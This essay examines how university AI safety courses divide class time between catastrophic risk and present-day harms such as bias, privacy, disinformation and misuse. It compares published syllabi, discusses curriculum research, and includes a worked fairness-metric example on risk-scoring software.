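# Bias, fairness and present-day misuse in courses on catastrophic AI risk

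## What the dispute is about

AI safety is the field that works to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Few universities taught it for credit before 2023, and its teachers disagree about which harms a course should cover. Some spend the whole term on catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of a society or larger, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI. Others give part of the term to present-day harms, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, disinformation, fraud and other misuse.

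The disagreement matters in practice because most instructors have only 10 to 14 weeks. The Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026), a graduate course at the University of Toronto, runs from 14 September to 9 December with a week off in October. At three hours a week, it has 36 hours of lectures, and two weeks on fairness would take six of them.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works part time at OpenAI, planned his AI safety course in public in 2025. In *Call for suggestions* he listed the ways AI could go wrong that he hoped to cover, including bias and surveillance as well as misuse and loss of control. He also wanted to include lessons from aviation and drug safety, some policy and some forecasting, while keeping 80% of the course technical. He admitted that these wishes were "somewhat conflicting". By September, in *Learnings from AI safety course so far*,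 he was calling the course a "tasting menu" and granting that many of the topics deserved courses of their own.

### The harms in question

Instructors often keep one present-day harm and drop another, so it helps to define the four main ones separately.

Discrimination is the unfair treatment of people because of attributes such as race, gender, age or religion. AI systems discriminate mostly through algorithmic bias, a systematic error or disadvantage that a system produces for one group compared with another. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert survey that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, describes a recent example in which the output of general-purpose systems becomes biased when the user writes in a certain dialect. Such bias can arise without anyone intending it, because developers train on text that is overwhelmingly English and Western, and the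 errors tend to affect the people the data leave out.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), the survey's second edition, defines privacy as a person's right to control who can access data about them and what happens to it. Language and image models memorise parts of their training data, and a model can leak someone's personal details to a stranger who types the right prompt.

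Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads on purpose. Misinformation is a broader term that includes honest mistakes. The familiar AI version of disinformation is the deepfake, a fabricated recording in which a real person appears to say or do something they never did. Disinformation can also be text, and Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which AI-written content changed people's beliefs as effectively as human-written content. They found that real-world manipulation of this kind was documented but not widespread.

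Misuse means deliberately using AI to cause harm. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their hacking. Its use for scams, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images is also well documented, although nobody has good figures on how common these are.

These categories overlap. A deepfake of a candidate is both disinformation and misuse, and a fake nude of a classmate is both misuse and a breach of privacy. Discrimination is different because it seldom requires a wrongdoer. A bank can use a lending model exactly as the vendor intended and still unfairly reject applicants. That is one reason an instructor may keep misuse in an AI safety course and leave fairness out.

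Misuse also ranges from everyday harms to catastrophic ones. Bengio and colleagues put scams and biological weapons under the same heading, "malicious use", and note that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice build such a weapon. The mechanism is the same in both cases. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that the user supplies the harmful aim and the system may follow instructions perfectly. What the user can achieve depends on their own abilities, the system's capabilities, and the outside tools and information available to them. Controls on who gets access, and for what purpose, therefore matter as much as how the model behaves.

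Misalignment, unlike misuse, is a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its designers or users intended. Most scenarios for losing control of AI begin with misalignment. Reducing one of these dangers can increase the other. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that misaligned artificial general intelligence (AI agents with general rather than narrow abilities) could cause a catastrophe, and that an aligned system also creates a substantial risk because it would serve a user who wants one. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly make such misuse more likely.

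Whose intentions count is less settled than the short definition suggests. Bengio and colleagues say they could be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. If society's norms count, a hiring system that marks down women is misaligned even when the employer who bought it is content with it. Much of the argument over teaching depends on whether to accept that society's norms count.

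The 2025 edition of the official survey had separate sections on bias and privacy. The 2026 edition has neither, because it narrows its subject to "emerging risks" at the frontier of general-purpose AI and leaves the broader social effects to other work. An instructor who drops fairness can cite the newer edition as a precedent, but a weak one, because policymakers can turn to other surveys for what it omits, while a student may take only one course.

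### Two research communities

The people who study these harms come from two traditions that began with different worries. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom argued that the outcome could be so good or so catastrophic that research on alignment had to come before the technology. Yudkowsky argued that nobody could control a superintelligence built with current methods, and that it would lead to human extinction. Effective altruism, a movement that looks for the causes where money and effort do the most good, made reducing such risks a long-term priority and has shaped the field since.

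A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned the philosophical worry into five problems that machine-learning researchers could work on. A system may cause damage while pursuing its goal (negative side effects), or find a way to score well without doing the job (reward hacking). People may be unable to check all of its work (scalable oversight). The system may try something disastrous while learning (safe exploration), or fail on inputs unlike those it was trained on (distributional shift).

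All five problems can arise without a superintelligence, and one of them, distributional shift, is also a common source of unfairness. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of a model meant to support expectant mothers in rural Malawi, which would not work as expected if its data came from mothers in urban Canada. The agenda therefore had more room for fairness than the field's origins would suggest, even if most of the people who took it up used it for other purposes.

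AI ethics is the research community centred on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of deployed systems. It grew from applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology, and much of its work concerns law and institutions, such as who should be held responsible when an automated decision harms someone. According to Roytburg and Miller, a safety researcher faced with a harmful system tends to look for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher looks for an old inequity that the system has absorbed and now applies at scale. The ethics researcher also asks whose interests the objective served. Ethics researchers therefore often favour regulation and a say for the people affected over a technical fix.

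Relations between the two communities have been strained. Many in AI ethics make what Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument, that a focus on catastrophic risk takes money, talent and attention away from harms that already fall on marginalised groups. The two communities also publish together less than one would expect given their subjects. A computer scientist who sets out to teach "AI safety" has usually trained in one of them and knows the other mainly by reputation.

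### From reading groups to the course catalogue

In 2020, a newcomer could learn about AI safety by reading many blog posts or asking a researcher for an hour of their time. A reading group in Cambridge, England, kept losing new members who could not follow the discussion, so one of its organisers and Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student there, put together a curriculum for beginners. The course moved online because of the pandemic, and 230 people from around the world applied to its second round. Participants in the eight-week programme, called AGI Safety Fundamentals, discussed readings in small groups.

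Student societies ran similar programmes. *AI safety university groups* reports that its writer knew of 16 societies with significant activities at first and about 30 by November 2022. Such programmes still exist. MAIA, a student group at MIT, offers an eight-week reading group, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), with no work outside the weekly meeting.

People join groups like these because the subject already worries them. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, could not assume the same of machine-learning researchers when it released a free online course. In *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, its staff observed that most existing resources assumed a reader unusually open to the idea of existential risk from AI. They gave the course lectures, readings and assignments, like a standard university course, so that professors could teach it themselves.

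Professors soon began teaching the subject, often with their own material. A philosophy instructor ran a 15-week course on AI risk in autumn 2023 and posted the syllabus as *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)*. In *About This Course*, the instructor of a graduate alignment course in winter 2024 wrote that, to their knowledge, this was only the fifth time a major university had taught alignment as a regular course, and that all but one of the others had appeared in the previous six months. Harvard's first AI safety course followed in autumn 2025. A grantmaker commenting on *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, an account by the head teaching assistant, invited faculty elsewhere to run the same seminar and offered possible help with administrative costs.

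The choice of topics came to matter in a new way once courses were offered for credit. A reading group can study whatever its members like, but a course for credit is listed in a catalogue beside other courses, some of which already cover the same topics. Georgia Tech's *CS 6603 AI Ethics* (2026) teaches techniques for reducing bias, and *Trustworthy AI, Spring 2026* (2026) lists bias, disinformation and human oversight as possible topics. A Stanford course on AI safety is described as covering topics from fairness to future risks. Because courses with different titles overlap in this way, a student can learn very little about a course's content from its title alone.

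The philosophy course was called "Philosophy and The Challenge of the Future", and one reader objected that nobody would expect a term on AI risk from such a general title. The instructor replied that the department sets the titles, that whoever teaches a course at that level chooses its focus, and that students had seen the description before they signed up. This is a fair defence, but it also shows that one person can decide much of what a course covers.

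Colleagues judge a course mostly by its syllabus. *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (2025) points out that a syllabus shows an institution's priorities, and that in AI education it is sometimes the only document that shows whether questions of justice are included. The paper scores ethics courses against a justice-oriented standard, but the point also applies to AI safety courses. A colleague who finds no session on discrimination in an AI safety syllabus may conclude that the instructor thinks discrimination is unimportant, when the instructor only assumed that a separate ethics course covered it.

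### Four views

Nobody has yet compared students from courses that settle the matter differently, so the views below compete on argument and indirect evidence.

Some instructors would leave fairness and privacy to other courses and limit AI safety courses to risks not covered elsewhere. The reasoning in *About This Course* favors this division. It calls privacy, fairness and misinformation pressing problems, but says they follow directly from what people built the systems to do, whereas general and autonomous systems create dangers in fields where nobody thought to check.

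Others hold that AI safety covers every harm from AI and that a course should teach it as one subject. Barak's *Thoughts on AI safety* (2023) gives a similarly broad definition, in which the goal is to protect individuals or society at large from harm. Its opening example is people hurt in crashes of self-driving cars.

A course can also keep misalignment at the centre and teach bias as an example of it. In *Failure modes of teaching AI safety*, an instructor who has taught three rounds of an AI safety course recommends this when a student asks about sexist or racist algorithms. The instructor suggests showing the student that these algorithms are a form of misalignment that is "happening right now".

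The remaining view puts present harms first, and its holders use almost the same words to move the discussion in the opposite direction. Ansaf Salleb-Aouissi teaches AI ethics, not AI safety, at Columbia. Columbia University's *Teaching Future Engineers to Question AI* describes her summer class of 32 drifting into questions about sentient machines and whether anyone could control them. She turns the discussion to hiring, lending and face recognition, telling the students that "the harm is happening right now" and that they don't need a future superintelligence to see AI do damage.

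## How existing courses divide their class time and what that signals

Many instructors post schedules online that show how they divided the term. Five of these are for courses on AI safety. Elad Hazan taught a seminar on safety and alignment at Princeton in 2023, according to his comment on *Call for suggestions*, and Peter Henderson later taught a newer version, Princeton University's *COS 598A* (2025). Max Lamparth taught CS120, an introduction to the field, at Stanford University (2024). Barak's plans became Harvard University's *CS 2881R* (2025). The Center for AI Safety offers an online course whose undated outline, *Curriculum*, goes with Dan Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*.

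Two other kinds of course provide a contrast. Ferdinando Fioretto's spring 2025 seminar at the University of Virginia covers responsible AI, particularly privacy, fairness and robustness. CS 309 at the University of Texas at Austin is an AI literacy course open to undergraduates who have never programmed. In *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (2025), Xu, Procko and colleagues describe how they taught it in autumn 2024.

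The table below counts a session towards a harm if the session's title contains that harm or a close synonym. A session on two harms counts under both. The misuse column includes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the model reads) and red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points). Required readings are a second check, and for some courses they give a different result.

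This rule can miss relevant teaching, since an instructor can spend an hour on bias under a title like "The Impact of Data". Sessions also differ in length. A Princeton or Harvard session runs for nearly three hours, while other courses meet twice a week for less time, so comparisons within a course are safer than comparisons between courses. The seven courses are not a representative sample, since all are American and have teachers who publish detailed schedules.

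| Course and date | Units listed | Fairness or bias | Privacy or surveillance | Disinformation or persuasion | Misuse or attacks | Most of the remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazan, Princeton, 2023 | 10 topics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 (topics 5, 9) | Alignment, interpretability, economics |
| Henderson, Princeton University, spring 2025 | 12 meetings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 (meetings 2, 9) | Alignment, oversight, governance |
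| Lamparth, Stanford University, autumn 2024 | 19 meetings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (meeting 7) | Human preferences, interpretability, validation |
| Barak, Harvard University, autumn 2025 | 13 meetings | 0 | 1 (meeting 12) | 1 (meeting 11) | 1 (meeting 3) | Training, model specifications, deception, economics |
| Center for AI Safety, *Curriculum*, undated | 8 weeks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (but part of week 2) | Technical challenges, coordination, governance |
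| Fioretto, Virginia, spring 2025 | 25 meetings | 9 (meetings 4–11, 22) | 9 (meetings 2–4, 18–23) | 0 | 5 (meetings 13–17) | Distribution shift, evaluation |
| UT Austin CS 309, autumn 2024, in Xu and colleagues | 14 weeks | 1 (week 10) | 0 | 1 (week 11) | 0 | How AI works; one week on alignment and existential threats |

None of the 62 units in the five safety courses has fairness, bias or discrimination in its title. Disinformation is missing too, unless one counts Harvard's session on persuasion. Attacks and misuse appear in unit titles in four of the five courses, and the fifth covers malicious use in its second week. The instructors kept misuse, which needs an attacker, and dropped bias, which usually doesn't, so they were not simply separating present harms from future ones.

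The courses kept mostly the technical side of misuse. Henderson's second meeting covers how to stop an adversary from misusing a model, and nearly all of its suggested readings are about breaking or defending a model's safeguards. The readings don't explain how fraudsters use AI or what happens to their victims.

Fioretto's seminar does nearly the reverse. Sixteen of its 25 meetings concern fairness or privacy. Its "Safety" block covers distribution shift, poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from), adversarial robustness, prompt injection and jailbreaking. After an opening class on safety and alignment, no class title refers to losing control of AI. Its students would take "safety" to mean roughly that a system keeps working when conditions change or somebody attacks it.

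CS 309 is the only course in the table that treats present-day harms and catastrophic risk evenly. Bias, disinformation, effects on work, and "AI Alignment and Existential Threats" get a week each. The course covers these topics in less depth because it spends half of the term explaining how AI works.

### What the titles hide

Hazan told students in his course description that the topics "will not include AI fairness", which he called important and said other courses covered. His introductory reading list nevertheless includes Kelsey Piper's 2022 article about two deeply divided factions that both want to prevent AI dangers, which he describes as being about the difference between AI ethics and AI safety. The course ends with criticism of AI risk, and the reading list for that topic includes a heading "From AI ethics". Students therefore met AI ethics as a rival faction and a source of objections,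 in a course that left out the research on bias for which the community is best known. That may be worse than not mentioning the community at all, although a good class discussion could have corrected the impression.

Henderson's description has no such exclusion and lists "sociotechnical AI safety" as a topic. Half of the sixth meeting covered it, after a guest lecture by Barak. One of the ten suggested readings is a study by Chouldechova and colleagues of an algorithm that helps staff screen calls to a child-maltreatment hotline, the kind of case fairness researchers study. Two meetings earlier, in a session on overseeing AI at scale, Henderson asked "Whose values?" and suggested work on how people from different cultures want models to behave. A student interested in who gets left out could find relevant material in the course, though it was listed under other names.

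Lamparth's description of the Stanford course mentions fairness, which is most likely to come up in his lecture on the impact of data and in Jared Moore's guest lecture, "Multivalue Alignment and AI Ethics". The course's diversity statement also shows concern about whose views count. It notes that white men in rich countries wrote much of the literature on existential risk, and that the staff deliberately chose readings from a wider range of scholars.

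In early 2025, Lamparth taught a session on bias in a Stanford course on AI governance, where he and Anka Reuel were the main instructors. The session, in the ninth week, covered AI systems that fit Western norms too closely and marginalise other perspectives. Its summary includes technical methods for reducing these biases, so the material would also have suited the safety course. This suggests that the boundary between the two courses can depend on convenience.

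The change from plan to schedule is easiest to follow at Harvard. Of the harms on Barak's original list, surveillance shared a session title with military uses. Content policy got its own session, with a guest from OpenAI's product policy team, and so did emotional reliance and persuasion. People already rely on chatbots emotionally and companies already moderate content, so the course was not restricted to distant catastrophes. Bias was also on Barak's list but appeared in no session title, though he may have discussed it under one of the other headings.

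The Harvard page also shows that a posted schedule is weak evidence of how a course uses its class time. Under "Emotional Reliance and Persuasion", it lists regulatory approaches, standards and audits, which look like leftovers from an earlier plan for that date.

In the Center for AI Safety's textbook, fairness is section 6.3, one of nine sections in the chapter on machine ethics and one of 54 in the eight main chapters, counting introductions and conclusions. Malicious use comes much earlier, in section 1.2, in the chapter on catastrophic risks. The accompanying course outline is inconsistent, so whether a class reads about fairness could depend on which part of the outline its instructor follows. A list of chapters at the top of *Curriculum* assigns machine ethics to week 6, but the detailed syllabus below it gives that week to limiting the spread of dangerous AI systems and omits machine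 ethics.

A count of titles can also miss material on bias in technical homework. In a CS 309 assignment called "Machine Learning", students trained an image classifier and then worked out where it made mistakes. They saw that when most of the examples come from one category, a model can have high overall accuracy and still do badly on the rarer ones. A face recognition system that fails mainly on a minority group can look accurate for the same reason.

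### Newer courses

The Princeton, Stanford and Harvard schedules appear to be the latest public versions of those courses. Newer courses are mostly more technical. Scott Niekum taught AI alignment at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in spring 2026, and one of the 26 meetings in UMass' *CS 690S* (2026) is titled "AI risks". The rest cover learning from demonstrations, learning from human feedback, interpretability and similar methods. IIT Kharagpur's *Course Webpage for Spring Semester, 2026* (2026) defines AI safety as preventing "accidents, misuse or other harmful consequences". Its 17 topics include jailbreaks, watermarking and several ways of editing a model, but not fairness or privacy.

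The University of Tübingen's *AI Safety* (2026), a master's course taught last summer, has the same gap. Its module description lists jailbreaks, hallucinations, oversight, watermarking and copyright. The Fields Institute course in Toronto this autumn has ten weeks of mathematical topics followed by two of student presentations. Week 4 covers jailbreaks, but no week covers fairness, privacy or disinformation. Students could still encounter fairness in section 6.3 of the Hendrycks textbook, which is a suggested reading.

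Not all of these courses give fairness little time because their instructors think it matters less. Courses like those at Amherst and Kharagpur spend little time on catastrophe either. Their instructors teach methods and let students decide which harms to use them against. Hazan chose differently, spending sessions on the economic and security implications of artificial general intelligence and leaving fairness to others.

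UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)* (2025) has a week called "Societal Risks". Yu-Xiang Wang lectured on data privacy and copyright on Tuesday, and Thursday's session covered existential threats, with a discussion of "AI Doomers vs Boomers". Wang then devoted four of the 16 taught sessions to detecting and watermarking AI-generated content, and none to fairness. Few people would argue that watermarking deserves four times as much attention as human extinction, so this split more likely reflects what an instructor knows well, or what makes for good exercises, than how important each topic is.

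The University of Hong Kong's *CCAI9003 Artificial Intelligence* departs from the pattern in its readings. The course description opens with a "potentially catastrophic risk to humanity", and the first learning outcome is to communicate well about such risks. However, one of the 11 required readings is "Machine bias", the news organisation ProPublica's 2016 investigation of software that American courts used to predict reoffending. Another, from the AI Now Institute, is about the power of technology companies. The bias reading appears under "Beneficial AI and Machine Ethics", which is also the name of the textbook chapter that contains fairness. The page lists readings but not sessions, so a count based on titles alone would have missed both readings.

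Choosing what to cover is harder in a short course. The University of Oxford's five-day course *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025) had four broad topics. One was the sociotechnical aspects of alignment, which may or may not have included fairness.

### What students can infer from a schedule

Students seldom hear why an instructor left something out, but they see how often a subject comes up and when, whether they have to read about it, and whether it affects their grade. These clues to its importance can conflict within a single course.

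The number of sessions depends heavily on how the instructor organises the material. In *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education*, Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris (2026) mapped six courses in detail, including one on fairness in machine learning and one on ethics in language processing. All six dealt with harms such as bias, privacy risks and misinformation. Some tied each harm to a choice about data, design or evaluation. Others criticised whole platforms without always tracing the harm to a cause in the system, and the courses strongest in social critique often left the technical mechanism partly unexplained. Courses linked the system, the harm and the students' skills most clearly when they covered all three in a single case or project.

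Zare and colleagues studied only six courses and present the work as unfinished, but their finding is directly relevant to any count of sessions. A course that spends ten minutes on bias in each of six lectures would score zero in the table above, yet it might teach the subject better than a course with one isolated lecture on it.

A topic's place in the term has long been treated as a sign of its priority. *More Than "If Time Allows"* (Garrett, Beard and Fiesler, 2020) studied 31 stand-alone AI ethics courses and 20 technical AI courses that included some ethics. Its title refers to the habit of leaving ethics to the end of a technical course, where it is the first topic cut when the class falls behind. The 20 technical courses came from an earlier review by Saltz and colleagues, which covered nearly 200 courses in AI, machine learning and data science and found that only 12% of the technical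 ones mentioned any ethical topic.

A topic may also come late in a course because it builds on earlier material. CS 309 covers bias in week 10, after two weeks on machine learning and one on language models, and students who know how a model learns from data are better prepared to understand how it learns a prejudice. Existential threats come even later, in week 13, which suggests that a late slot doesn't necessarily mean low priority. Similarly, an Amherst course devoted to alignment covers "AI risks" in the 20th of 26 meetings. A topic's position is better evidence of its priority when it could have been taught at any point, or when the schedule marks it as the part to drop.

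Garrett and colleagues also found that ethics courses had the opposite emphasis to today's safety syllabi. Bias appeared in 87% of the ethics courses and privacy in 32%, while the future of AI, a category that included superintelligence, appeared in 26%. The last figure probably understates coverage of existential threats, because some courses raised them under philosophy instead. The researchers warned against treating these percentages as a strong signal of relative importance, because the categories overlapped and the sample leaned towards instructors who share their materials online. With that caveat, the figures suggest that ethics instructors were leaving out catastrophic risk well before most of the safety courses existed.

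Students learn more about a course's priorities from its required reading than from a title, provided somebody checks that they have done it. At Hong Kong every student has to read about biased court software. At Princeton in 2025 students chose from suggested papers or proposed their own, so the hotline study might have gone unread. Lamparth's weekly quizzes covered required readings and only those optional ones that a lecture had dealt with. Busy students in such a course are likely to skip a fairness paper on the optional list.

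Graded work probably has the largest effect on how students spend their time. HKU estimates that its course takes 132 hours, with 36 spent in lectures and tutorials, 60 on reading and 36 on assessed work. Comparing only class sessions therefore leaves out nearly three quarters of what students do. The Tübingen module similarly has 60 hours of class and 120 of private study.

In Fioretto's seminar, groups of students present the papers and write reports on them, and six of the seven groups had to prepare a fairness session. In CS 309, the graded work doesn't match the division of class time. None of the five homework assignments falls in the weeks on bias, disinformation, work or existential threats. For the final project, though, each student must choose an AI tool, evaluate its risks and examine one of them in depth, using the ethical frameworks from the start of the term. That risk could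 be discrimination or loss of control.

The research courses let students choose more of their work. Half of the grade in Henderson's course came from a project on a topic that the students chose, and 35% came from two debates about papers. A team could have measured bias in a language model, but no session would have prepared them for it. The gallery of final projects in Harvard University's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) describes work ranging from interpretability and alignment to adversarial robustness and governance, roughly the same topics as Barak's lectures. Students who choose their own topics tend to stay near what they have just learned, so topics that an instructor leaves out of the sessions are likely to be missing from the projects too.

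### How other people read a syllabus

In *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (2025), Kenya Andrews, Deborah Dormah Kanubala and three colleagues tried to find out whether readers in different jobs would judge a syllabus differently. They collected 24 syllabi, 18 of them for graduate courses, from 16 American institutions. They wrote a rubric of 20 criteria, each scored from 0 ("not evident") to 3 ("fully evident"). Some criteria concerned teaching, such as whether students could get the readings, and others concerned content, such as whether the course named specific harms.

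Andrews and colleagues then had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, score every syllabus four times, as an instructor, a department chair, an internal evaluator and an external evaluator. The simulated instructors and internal evaluators largely agreed. The simulated chairs gave markedly lower marks, especially for accessible resources and range of perspectives. The researchers suggest that people close to the teaching notice efforts that administrators overlook.

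The method is too weak to support that conclusion. One model played all four parts, each with its own prompt, so the gap may reflect the prompts more than the views of department chairs. The model was also unreliable at simple tasks. When the researchers asked it for general trends, it counted more syllabi than they had given it, though they checked their reported counts by hand. We still don't know whether a real chair would think less of a safety course with no session on discrimination.

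All 24 courses covered fairness, ethics or a related subject, but fairness was a main focus in only 10 of the 18 graduate courses. Eleven of the graduate courses and three of the six undergraduate courses included any element of justice, as the researchers defined it. The most common main text, Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, was assigned in only four courses. An instructor who plans to cut fairness from a safety course and leave it to an ethics course should first check the ethics syllabus, which may focus on professional codes, law or data governance instead.

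### Whether the division changes students' priorities

Everything so far concerns what a syllabus might lead people to believe. No study appears to have measured whether students care less about discrimination after a safety course that omits fairness, or less about catastrophe after one that spends a week on fairness. The studies by Zare, Garrett, Andrews and their colleagues all examined documents and did not follow students.

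The worry is reasonable. *Integrating Ethics into Introductory Programming Classes* argues that when instructors pass over ethical problems that come up in technical work, they risk teaching that ethics "is for someone else to worry about". By that reasoning, an explicit referral like Hazan's should do less damage than silence. The newer technical courses mostly don't mention the subject, so students have to guess whether the instructor thought it was unimportant or out of scope, or never thought about it.

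The nearest evidence on effects comes from the University of Toronto, where Diane Horton and colleagues add short ethics modules to ordinary computer science courses. Abstracts in the university's *Publications and Presentations* describe three studies. In 2022 they reported that two modules in a second programming course significantly raised students' interest in ethics and technology and their confidence in spotting and discussing ethical problems. In 2023 they studied students who had taken modules in several courses and concluded that "more is not necessarily better" and that a modest number, spread over the degree, might be enough to sustain the change. In 2024 they found signs that the modules also helped students recognise ethical problems in their first research and industry jobs, but called for further assessment.

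If this carries over to AI safety courses, one well-designed session on bias could achieve much of what an instructor can hope for, and a second or third might add little. That would weaken both the complaint that fairness takes up too much of a crowded term and the case for giving it a large share.

We should be careful with that inference for two reasons. Horton and colleagues measured interest and confidence in ethics generally, and a student can gain both without changing their mind about whether discrimination matters more than extinction. They also tested what happens when instructors add ethics to a course that had little of it. Their result doesn't show that leaving fairness out of a safety course lowers students' interest in ethics, especially when the rest of the course is about harm.

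Self-selection would complicate any direct test. In Windows on Theory's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), Barak assumed that anyone considering the Harvard course already knew AI might change the world profoundly, and he required applicants to complete a "Homework Zero" before they could get a seat. Applicants who do this have probably formed a view about which dangers matter, so asking them to rank the harms at the end of term would reveal little unless someone had also asked them at the start. Of the 65 students, 44 completed the usual end-of-term survey, Harvard University's *2025 Fall Harvard FAS Course Evaluation* (2025), but their ratings of the course and its materials cannot show whether it changed what they worry about.

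## The case for leaving fairness and privacy to other courses

Hazan explained in one sentence that he left fairness out of his 2023 Princeton seminar because other courses covered it. Instructors who agree with this division of labour can add three more arguments. First, a single session misrepresents a field as developed as fairness research. Second, a course needs a shared question, and losing control of AI raises problems that biased lending does not. Third, if a university has only one course on catastrophic risk, that course should teach what students can't learn anywhere else. An instructor can accept one of these arguments and reject the rest, and they lead to different syllabi.

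### What the catalogues list

Safety instructors who spend a week on fairness have usually trained in another field. If a specialist teaches a full-term course on fairness, that week gives students a weaker version of a course they could have taken, and it takes a week away from topics the specialist doesn't teach. Such courses are fairly common, and recent examples include the University of Chicago's *Engineering for Ethics, Privacy, and Fairness in Computer Systems* (2026) and Boston University's *CS 391B* (2025). But this argument applies only if the other course exists at the same university and the same students can take it.

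The case for relying on other courses nearly failed at Princeton. Princeton University's *Course Schedule* (2023) lists Hazan's seminar on Wednesdays from 1:30 to 4:20 and Aleksandra Korolova's graduate seminar on privacy on Wednesdays from 2:00 to 4:50, so nobody could attend both. Fairness was easier to find, because Arvind Narayanan taught Ethics of Computing on Tuesday and Thursday mornings. Princeton Alumni Weekly reports that Narayanan started the course that term after noticing that none of the department's dozens of courses covered computing ethics broadly. About 100 students took it. According to Princeton University's *COS 350*, the class went straight from the introductory lecture to fairness in machine learning, and the first assignment was to train a model that was as accurate as possible while discriminating as little as possible.

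The following spring Lydia Liu taught a graduate seminar, Princeton University's *COS 598I (Spring 2024): Responsible AI in Societal Deployment* (2024). It had the same prerequisite as Hazan's course and was also open to undergraduates, so his students could take it next. For that one year, dividing the topics between courses worked very well, at least for fairness.

It may not have lasted, since a later, undated edition of Princeton University's *Course Schedule* doesn't list Ethics of Computing, a fairness seminar or a course on AI safety. Related teaching continues in other departments. Princeton Center for Digital Humanities' *Check Out Our Curated Spring ’26 Course List* (2025) includes Ruha Benjamin's course on race, technology and justice, and the center's *Fall 2026 Course List* (2026) includes Steven Kelts's course on technology and ethics and Zeynep Tufekci's on regulating AI. A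 student might learn more about discrimination from Benjamin than from a computer scientist, but probably wouldn't learn to measure it in a model.

Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, lists six course numbers with fairness or privacy in the title and one for AI safety, though some of the six seem to be versions of the same course. A listed course may not be taught this year, and none of the six is among the nine computer science courses that the school guarantees annually. The school's *Course Listing* for the current academic year has Cynthia Dwork teaching privacy, fairness and statistical validity in spring 2027.

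Harvard's degree rules also give students little reason to take both subjects. Computer science courses have tags that count towards requirements, and Barak's course shares the tag "Computation and the World" with five of the six fairness and privacy courses. A student who needs a course with that tag can take AI safety instead of fairness, or take Machine Learning, which also has the tag, and skip both.

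Some of the other courses are hard to get into. Harvard Law School's *Fairness and Privacy* (2024) admitted students only by permission. They had to send a letter and a CV by 15 June for a course that started in the autumn, so a student who first heard about algorithmic bias in September was too late to apply. Neither Princeton nor Harvard appears to have published enrolment figures showing how many safety students also study fairness.

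Instructors also apply the rule unevenly. Barak's session on attacks covered buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the memory set aside for it, though Harvard's Systems Security course teaches them too. Another of his sessions was on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and the Harvard list also has a separate course on that. He presumably repeated this material because it helps students understand AI safety, which is a good reason, but then overlap with another course can't be enough to exclude fairness.

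A safety course can still cover fairness when the university has a separate course on it. In spring 2024 Stanford University had a full course on detecting and reducing algorithmic bias, with three homework assignments and a final project, yet the description of its safety course also mentions fairness. Narayanan, whose class was the obvious one for Hazan to send people to, told Princeton Alumni Weekly that he hoped most of the department's courses would eventually include ethics. He thought that teaching the technical details without ethics was a missed opportunity.

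### What one session can teach

An example makes the depth argument easier to judge. Researchers often define fairness through a fairness metric, a statistical condition that a system must meet across groups. Suppose a court uses software that labels some defendants high-risk, and half of the defendants in group A and a fifth of those in group B go on to reoffend. In both groups, the software labels 60% of the people who will reoffend as high-risk, and 60% of the people it labels high-risk reoffend. By those two measures, it treats the groups alike.

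Among defendants who would not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely as those in group B to be labeled high-risk. Out of 100 people in group A, the software labels 50 as high-risk, including 20 of the 50 who would not reoffend, or 40%. Out of 100 people in group B, it labels 20 as high-risk, including 8 of the 80 who would not reoffend, or 10%.

Better engineering can't remove the conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *t* the share of reoffenders whom the software catches, and *v* the share of labelled people who do reoffend. The false positive rate is then

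*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*.

If two groups have the same *t* and *v* but different *p*, their false positive rates must also differ, unless the software never labels anyone wrongly.

A good teacher can cover that in an hour, so the depth argument is wrong if it means that one session can teach nothing worthwhile. But an hour leaves out how to choose between the metrics and whether a metric was the right tool at all. A student who saw only the formula could easily conclude that fairness is an algebra problem with no solution. Northwestern University's *COMP_SCI 396* starts from the position that no single definition of fairness suits every model, task or dataset. Liu's students reached fairness metrics in the fourth of 12 weeks. They spent the fifth on causality, with reading on how civil rights violations distort police data and the predictions made from them. Later they studied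 what happens to people after a system goes into use, and how outsiders audit Facebook's delivery of job ads.

Privacy has the same problem. Pomona College scheduled five consecutive meetings on privacy in its autumn 2026 ethics course, on topics from anonymity to legal rights. One was on differential privacy, which adds calculated noise to published statistics so that they reveal very little about any one person.

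However, the argument also counts against much of what safety courses keep. One session at Harvard covered autonomous weapons, the risk of military escalation and mass surveillance, and another covered the effects of AI on jobs, productivity and inequality. A single meeting at Princeton in 2025 was meant to cover concentration of power, liability and regulation, with suggested readings from tort law, antitrust and employment law. Economics and law are much older than fairness research, and economists and lawyers could reasonably complain about a token session too.

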